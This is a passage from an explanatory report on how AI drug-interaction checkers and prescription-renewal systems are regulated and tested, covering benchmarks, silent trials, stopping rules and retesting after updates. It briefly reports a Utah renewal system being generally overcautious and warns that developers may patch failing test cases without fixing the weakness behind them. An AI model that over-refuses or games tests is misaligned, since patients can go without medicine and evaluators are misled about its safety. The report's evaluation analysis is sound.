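The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation. Under EU guidance from 2020, this evaluation should include the same three kinds of evidence as in the document that the FDA withdrew. A benchmark score could support the claim that the software processes information correctly, but the maker would normally also need evidence that the software's output is useful for the intended patients. An American company could therefore sell an exempt checker to US hospitals but need an outside assessment to sell the same product in the EU.

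The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, which include AI-based medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers will have to manage risks, keep logs, state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it, with attention to automation bias. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for drug checkers. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to August 2028 for medical devices, including drug checkers. The device rules already apply.

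In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks at the intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is. Great Britain's classification rules come from an older EU law, which lets the makers of much decision-support software declare compliance themselves.

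The National Health Service has separate safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Both require a clinical safety officer, a log of possible hazards and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. For example, a hospital adopting the model from the NHS study would have to consider what happens if the model mistakes two tablet strengths for a duplicate prescription. A benchmark score could be part of the written case, but neither standard has a pass mark, so much depends on the judgement of the people who write the case.

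China regulates prescribing more strictly. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules for online medical care require the treating doctor to issue the prescription personally and forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Under these rules, a system could not prescribe by itself, however well it scored on a benchmark.

### Lighter or stricter rules

Those who want lighter rules argue that demanding evidence too early keeps useful tools from patients. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the agency's stricter 2022 guidance had argued that some of its conditions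 had no basis in the law Congress passed. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Margaret Busse, who heads the department, says the state's approach strikes "a vital balance between fostering innovation and ensuring consumer safety".

A more specific proposal is to collect more of the evidence after a product's launch. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and that paying for it "can bankrupt companies before they get to market". Its clients would benefit from the change, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz notes that the FDA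 has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Advocates of stricter rules fear that too many products will escape both kinds of scrutiny. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026) warns that the January guidance "meaningfully expands the space in which sophisticated decision logic can operate" without FDA oversight, and that the quality of explanations will vary. Owens told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring products after launch are "still looser than they should be". Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want developers to answer for the safety of these devices, since the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The exemption, by contrast, relies on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes.

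Some companies want clearer rules too. Sharif Vakili, who runs UpDoc, told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies face a patchwork of regulations or a backlash after other companies behave badly. Lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman said most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while their makers wait to learn what the agency will require.

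The proposal to accept less evidence before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards is reasonable for devices, provided that the monitoring can detect harm. It would not help with an exempt drug checker, because device law does not require its maker to test it before launch or report injuries afterwards.

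## How much evidence an approval would need

American, European and British rules set no pass mark for a drug checker. Anyone who wanted to set one would have to decide how often the checker may fail, and how many cases are needed to show that it fails no more often than that.

### What a perfect score allows

A model that fails on 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting 100 independent cases right, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score on 100 independent cases therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%. For *n* independent cases with no failures, the limit is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 people that report no serious side effects.

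| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 (the basic NOHARM cases) | 3% |
| 206 (the NHS patients with a problem) | 1.5% |
| 2,443 (all of RxSafeBench) | 0.12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

No model has a perfect score on either benchmark. In the NHS study, the model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but Normand and colleagues, using a slightly stricter method, report that it could still miss up to 1.8% of such patients.

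British prescribers issue more than 1.2 billion prescriptions a year, so even a failure rate of 0.12% could let through many dangerous ones. Suppose that 1% of prescriptions are dangerous enough to need a warning. A checker that missed 0.12% of those 12 million would let through about 15,000 a year, and one that missed 3% would let through 360,000.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. NOHARM's 1,100 cases are all versions of the same 100, and a model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. The true limit is therefore closer to 3% than to the 0.27% that 1,100 independent cases would give.

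The test cases must also resemble those the model will be used on. If a model fails on 0.1% of short vignettes and 10% of long records, and a fifth of a hospital's patients have long records, it will fail on about 2.1% of patients. That is 17 times the limit that a perfect score on 2,443 vignettes seemed to guarantee. Adding more short vignettes would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how often the model fails on long records.

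### What rare problems do to warnings

False alarms need the same treatment. Normand and colleagues estimated that in the general population their model would have 100% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity. With those figures held fixed, this is what 10,000 patients would produce:

| Patients with a problem | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.5% | 4,150 | 450 | 90% |
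| 5% | 500 | 732 | 41% |
| 0.14% | 14 | 769 | 2% |

The study's figures are 41.5% for any problem that calls for action and 0.14% for its eight prescribing safety indicators alone. The 5% is an illustrative value between the two.

If a pharmacist spends ten minutes on each flag, reviewing the 783 flags in the last row takes about 130 hours and finds 14 problems, or more than nine hours per problem. In the first row, each problem takes only about 11 minutes to find, but there are so many flags that reviewing them all takes 767 hours. The model flagged 46.3% of the general population, which would be almost a million of the 2.1 million adults in the database. No health service could review that many people quickly, even if nearly every flag were correct.

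Low predictive value also reduces the number of dangers staff catch. A pharmacist who finds that 55 of every 56 flags are wrong will soon skim them. If she reads only half, a model with perfect sensitivity will help her find only half the dangers.

The last row overstates this model's performance, because it assumes that the model would not flag other kinds of problem. If a hospital cared only about the eight indicators, and the model still flagged 46.3% of patients, about 0.3% of the flags would be correct. Specificity therefore depends on what counts as a problem, which someone has to decide before measuring it.

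The estimate of 100% sensitivity is also uncertain. It rests on 44 patients whom the model had not flagged and in whom the clinician found no problem. By the rule of three, up to about 7% of unflagged patients could have a problem. If 7% did, the model's sensitivity would be about 92%.

For half of the flags to be correct when only 0.14% of patients have a problem, the false-alarm rate must also be about 0.14%. Showing this would take more than 2,100 problem-free cases with no false alarms. The expert-written PsiBench has 181 scenarios that call for no flag. Even a model that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and about 8% of its flags would then be correct.

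### Stages of testing

Since no single test can supply all this evidence, most proposals for clinical AI divide the work into stages, with the cheaper tests first.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use and list the hazards | Uses for which the system lacks essential information | Whether the system works |
| Benchmark | Models that lack basic drug knowledge or warn about everything | Performance on real records |
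| Test on past local records | Models that misread the hospital's own data | Live data and the reactions of staff |
| Silent trial | Models that fail on current patients or answer too late | Whether anyone acts on the warnings |
| Supervised use with stopping rules | Frequent dangerous advice | Rare harms, and safety without supervision |
| Controlled trial | Large harmful effects on the outcomes it measures | Rare harms, other clinics and later versions |
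| Monitoring | A large decline that goes unnoticed | Harms that nobody reports or traces to the system |

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, lists what researchers should report about early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, does the same for studies of language models. Neither sets a required level of performance, so a hospital can use them to judge whether a study's report is complete, but not whether a system is safe enough.

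Other proposals would license AI much as states license clinicians. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) describes one. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would pass "national board examinations" for AI and then work under supervision in accredited centres, as new doctors do in residency. Its licence would state what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each health system would decide which of those functions to allow locally, and a board could suspend the licence.

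Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar licence in 2026 for systems that act without human supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. This is a weak filter for drug safety because even a small 2024 model reached the pass mark, and a model can score very well without ever having to leave a safe prescription alone. A drug checker needs an entrance test with many safe cases as well as dangerous ones.

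The next step is to test the model on the hospital's own records. Bergman calls this local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example of how a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients. To decide what to test locally, Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators list each assumption that links the benchmark to the clinic, such as that the medicine list is complete. The evaluators then test the assumptions that lack published evidence and could greatly affect performance. Raman and colleagues also want a shared database of tested assumptions, so that hospitals don't have to repeat all of each other's work.

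### What a silent trial adds

Past records can differ from the data of new patients. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model had seemed accurate during development, with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random infant with the condition than to a random infant without it. When the researchers ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians its output, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Age and the side of the affected kidney were distributed differently among the new infants, and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

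That model analysed images, and a language model may handle a change of format better. But a drug checker could fail in a similar way if a hospital changed how it codes doses or marks prescriptions as stopped. The case shows that a silent trial can expose such a fault before it affects anyone's care.

The size of a silent trial depends on how common dangerous prescriptions are. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of them, the trial must include 300, and the model must catch every one. Collecting 300 takes 6,000 prescriptions if 5% are dangerous, but about 214,000 if 0.14% are. Pharmacists must also review prescriptions the model did not flag, to find the dangerous ones it missed. For the rarest dangers, the only practical option is to add known dangerous cases to the test, and benchmarks are useful for this even late in the process.

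There is little agreed practice to follow. A review announced in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that researchers vary hugely in how they run silent trials and what they measure. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. Few of these studies monitored a system in live use, and much of the evidence came from radiology.

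### Stopping rules and controlled trials

If staff will see a model's output during a test, someone should decide beforehand which results would end the test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with predefined stopping criteria when a model's output directly influences what users do.

Suppose a hospital would accept dangerous advice in one case per 1,000, and plans to stop using a system if it gives dangerous advice a fourth time within the first 1,000 cases. A system exactly at the accepted rate would trigger this rule about 2% of the time. A system with ten times that rate would trigger it 99% of the time, but one with three times the rate would do so only about 35% of the time. Supervised use of this size can therefore rule out a system that far exceeds the accepted rate, but not one that exceeds it moderately. A stricter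 rule would catch more of these moderately dangerous systems but would also stop more acceptable ones.

A controlled trial can measure whether patients do better, but it has to be large when bad outcomes are uncommon. In the later Nairobi trial, treatment failed in about 2% of patients. A trial would need about 21,600 patients, more than twice Nairobi's 9,691, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Detecting a halving in the rate of a serious drug injury that affects one patient in 1,000 would take about 94,000 patients. Both figures are for trials that randomise individual patients, and randomising clinicians or clinics usually requires more.

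*AI as an intervention* notes that such trials are expensive and recommends first making the most of existing data and silent trials. A trial could need fewer patients if it measured something more common than injury, such as dangerous prescriptions that reach the patient. But its result would be weaker evidence, because rule-based alerts have changed prescribing without clearly preventing harm.

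### A second check behind a pharmacist

For a model that checks prescriptions after a pharmacist has done so, the fair comparison is with the pharmacist and the existing rule-based checker working together. Comparing the model with the pharmacist alone would test whether it could replace the pharmacist, which nobody is proposing.

In an invented example, a pharmacy handles 10,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are dangerous. The pharmacist and the old checker together catch 45. A model flags 48 of the 50, including four of the five they missed, along with 300 safe prescriptions. Its sensitivity is 96%, but it catches only four dangerous prescriptions that would otherwise have been missed, with 75 false alarms for each. A model that flagged only 30 of the 50 would be more useful if those 30 included all five missed prescriptions and it raised no more than 300 false alarms.

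The hospital can count these extra catches directly in a silent trial. Because a silent trial cannot show whether pharmacists become less careful once they know a model will check their work, the hospital should then compare pharmacists who have the model with those who don't. A fairly high miss rate is acceptable for this use, provided the pharmacists' own performance doesn't decline.

Sometimes there is no existing check. Normand and colleagues say that the NHS lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews, so many patients would otherwise get none. Comparing the model with no review is then a fair test of whether it helps those patients, but it leaves out the staff time spent on the model's flags. Staff could spend the same hours on ordinary reviews of high-risk patients, which already reduce harm, so the model should find more real problems per hour of staff time than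 those reviews do.

### Advice to patients

A patient who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen may have no professional to correct the answer. Testing has to include real patients describing their own medicines, because much depends on whether the model's questions cover the right things. A silent trial is of limited use here because patients never see the model's questions and so cannot answer them. A more realistic test would have a clinician read each reply before the patient does, followed by a randomized comparison of what people actually take.

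The choice of comparator can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 40% of people on warfarin who want ibuprofen take it if they get no advice, 10% do after using the chatbot, and 2% do after phoning a pharmacist. The chatbot then lowers the risk for people who would have asked nobody, but raises it for those who would have phoned. Researchers therefore need to find out what the chatbot's users would otherwise have done, and whether its availability makes people less likely to phone a pharmacist.

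### Renewal without supervision

An unsupervised renewal system needs the most evidence, because nobody reviews most of its decisions before the patient receives the drug. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physicians review the decisions for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives the prescription, and those for the next 1,000 afterwards (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy). They then review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

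If 2% of renewal requests were unsafe, the first 1,250 patients would include about 25 unsafe ones. A system that caught all 25 could still miss up to 11% of unsafe requests. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch 300 out of 300, which means reviewing about 15,000 requests or adding unsafe ones on purpose. The agreement also lists benchmarks for the three phases, such as how closely the system matches physicians, but doesn't set the levels it must reach.

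The monthly sample would detect a widespread fault but probably not a rare one. If the system processed 2,000 renewals a month and two were dangerous, a 5% sample would include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and a 10% sample about 19% of the time. Choosing riskier renewals for review, such as those for patients on many drugs, would find more mistakes for the same effort.

The fair comparison is with doctors' renewals, including the hurried ones. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another, and that the system was generally overcautious. This is encouraging but, like Doctronic's earlier 99% figure, it is weak evidence of how the system handles unsafe requests. A better test would give the same requests to the system and to several doctors, with extra unsafe cases mixed in,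 and count how many unsafe requests each approved. Overcaution can also harm patients if they run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor.

Some harm would take longer to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warns that patients who keep refilling without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A trial of a few weeks could not detect this. Researchers would have to check after a year or more whether patients' treatment was still appropriate, and do the same for patients whose doctors renew prescriptions without seeing them.

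### What to repeat after an update

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If a developer replaces the model, changes its instructions or connects a new drug database, the system may fail on cases it used to get right.

Repeating every stage after each update would be impractical, but a hospital can keep its test cases and run both the old and new versions on them. Suppose the old version flagged all 3,000 dangerous prescriptions in the stored set and the new one missed six. Pharmacists would need to examine only those six to decide whether the update is acceptable. The set must also include safe prescriptions, or an update that doubled the false alarms would pass. It needs new cases periodically, because developers who see the failures may fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

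Free-text advice is harder to re-test because two answers can be worded differently and still be equally safe. Language models can do the first comparison, but Liu, Qiu and colleagues found that the small graders they tested hardly agreed with one another. They recommend using several graders and publishing how well the graders agree. Clinicians should still read the answers on which the graders differ, and a sample of the rest.

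How much other testing to repeat after an update depends on what changed. If a drug database entry was corrected, rerunning the stored cases may be enough. A new model should also run silently beside the old one for a while, since live records contain problems that the stored cases lack. If the update changes how often staff see warnings, or lets the system act without approval, the earlier evidence about how staff use the system no longer applies, and supervised use has to start again. Bressman and colleagues also recommend that developers rerun updated benchmarks every year, which would catch gradual changes even if no single update seemed large enough to prompt retesting.

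### The objection from delay

Critics of long trials object that a model may be obsolete before the results appear, while patients go without a tool that could have helped them. Wu and colleagues make a related point about manual review, which they say cannot keep pace with new releases. Hospitals feel the urgency too. "There's pressure to get this stuff into people's hands," Maulin Shah of the Providence health system says in CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*

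Normand and colleagues cite estimates that medication errors cause between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year in the NHS. If a checker could prevent 1% of them, each year spent waiting for more evidence would mean between 17 and 220 avoidable deaths. A checker that increased these deaths by 1%, for example because pharmacists relied on it too much, would cause the same number of additional deaths for each year of use. No trial has shown that a language model reduces deaths or serious injuries from medicines, so both the size and direction of the effect are assumptions.

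Testing also need not take years. The later Nairobi trial enrolled its patients in about three months. A hospital pharmacy that handles 2,000 prescriptions a day could collect 6,000 for a silent trial in three days, though reviewing them would take longer. A health service that cannot install a checker in every clinic at once can choose at random which clinics go first, which gives it a controlled trial without delaying the rollout.

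The harder problem is that models become obsolete. The Nairobi tool used GPT-4o, which was already well behind the best models when the trial's results appeared. Some of the trial's findings, such as how often clinicians follow bad advice, may still apply to newer models, but nobody can be sure. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let developers update a model during a trial, under the trial's own oversight. The trial would then test the whole service, including how its developers check each new version. An average over several versions can hide a bad one, so the researchers would have to record which version each patient's clinician used.

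Fast approval is also easier to justify for some uses than for others. A hospital that already has pharmacists and a rule-based checker loses little by waiting a few months for a second check, but a rural clinic that has lost its doctors may lose much more. Bergman argues that only systems working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. But the licence that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose for a system in such a clinic would first require exams and a period of supervised work, and would expire after a year or two unless the system qualified for renewal.
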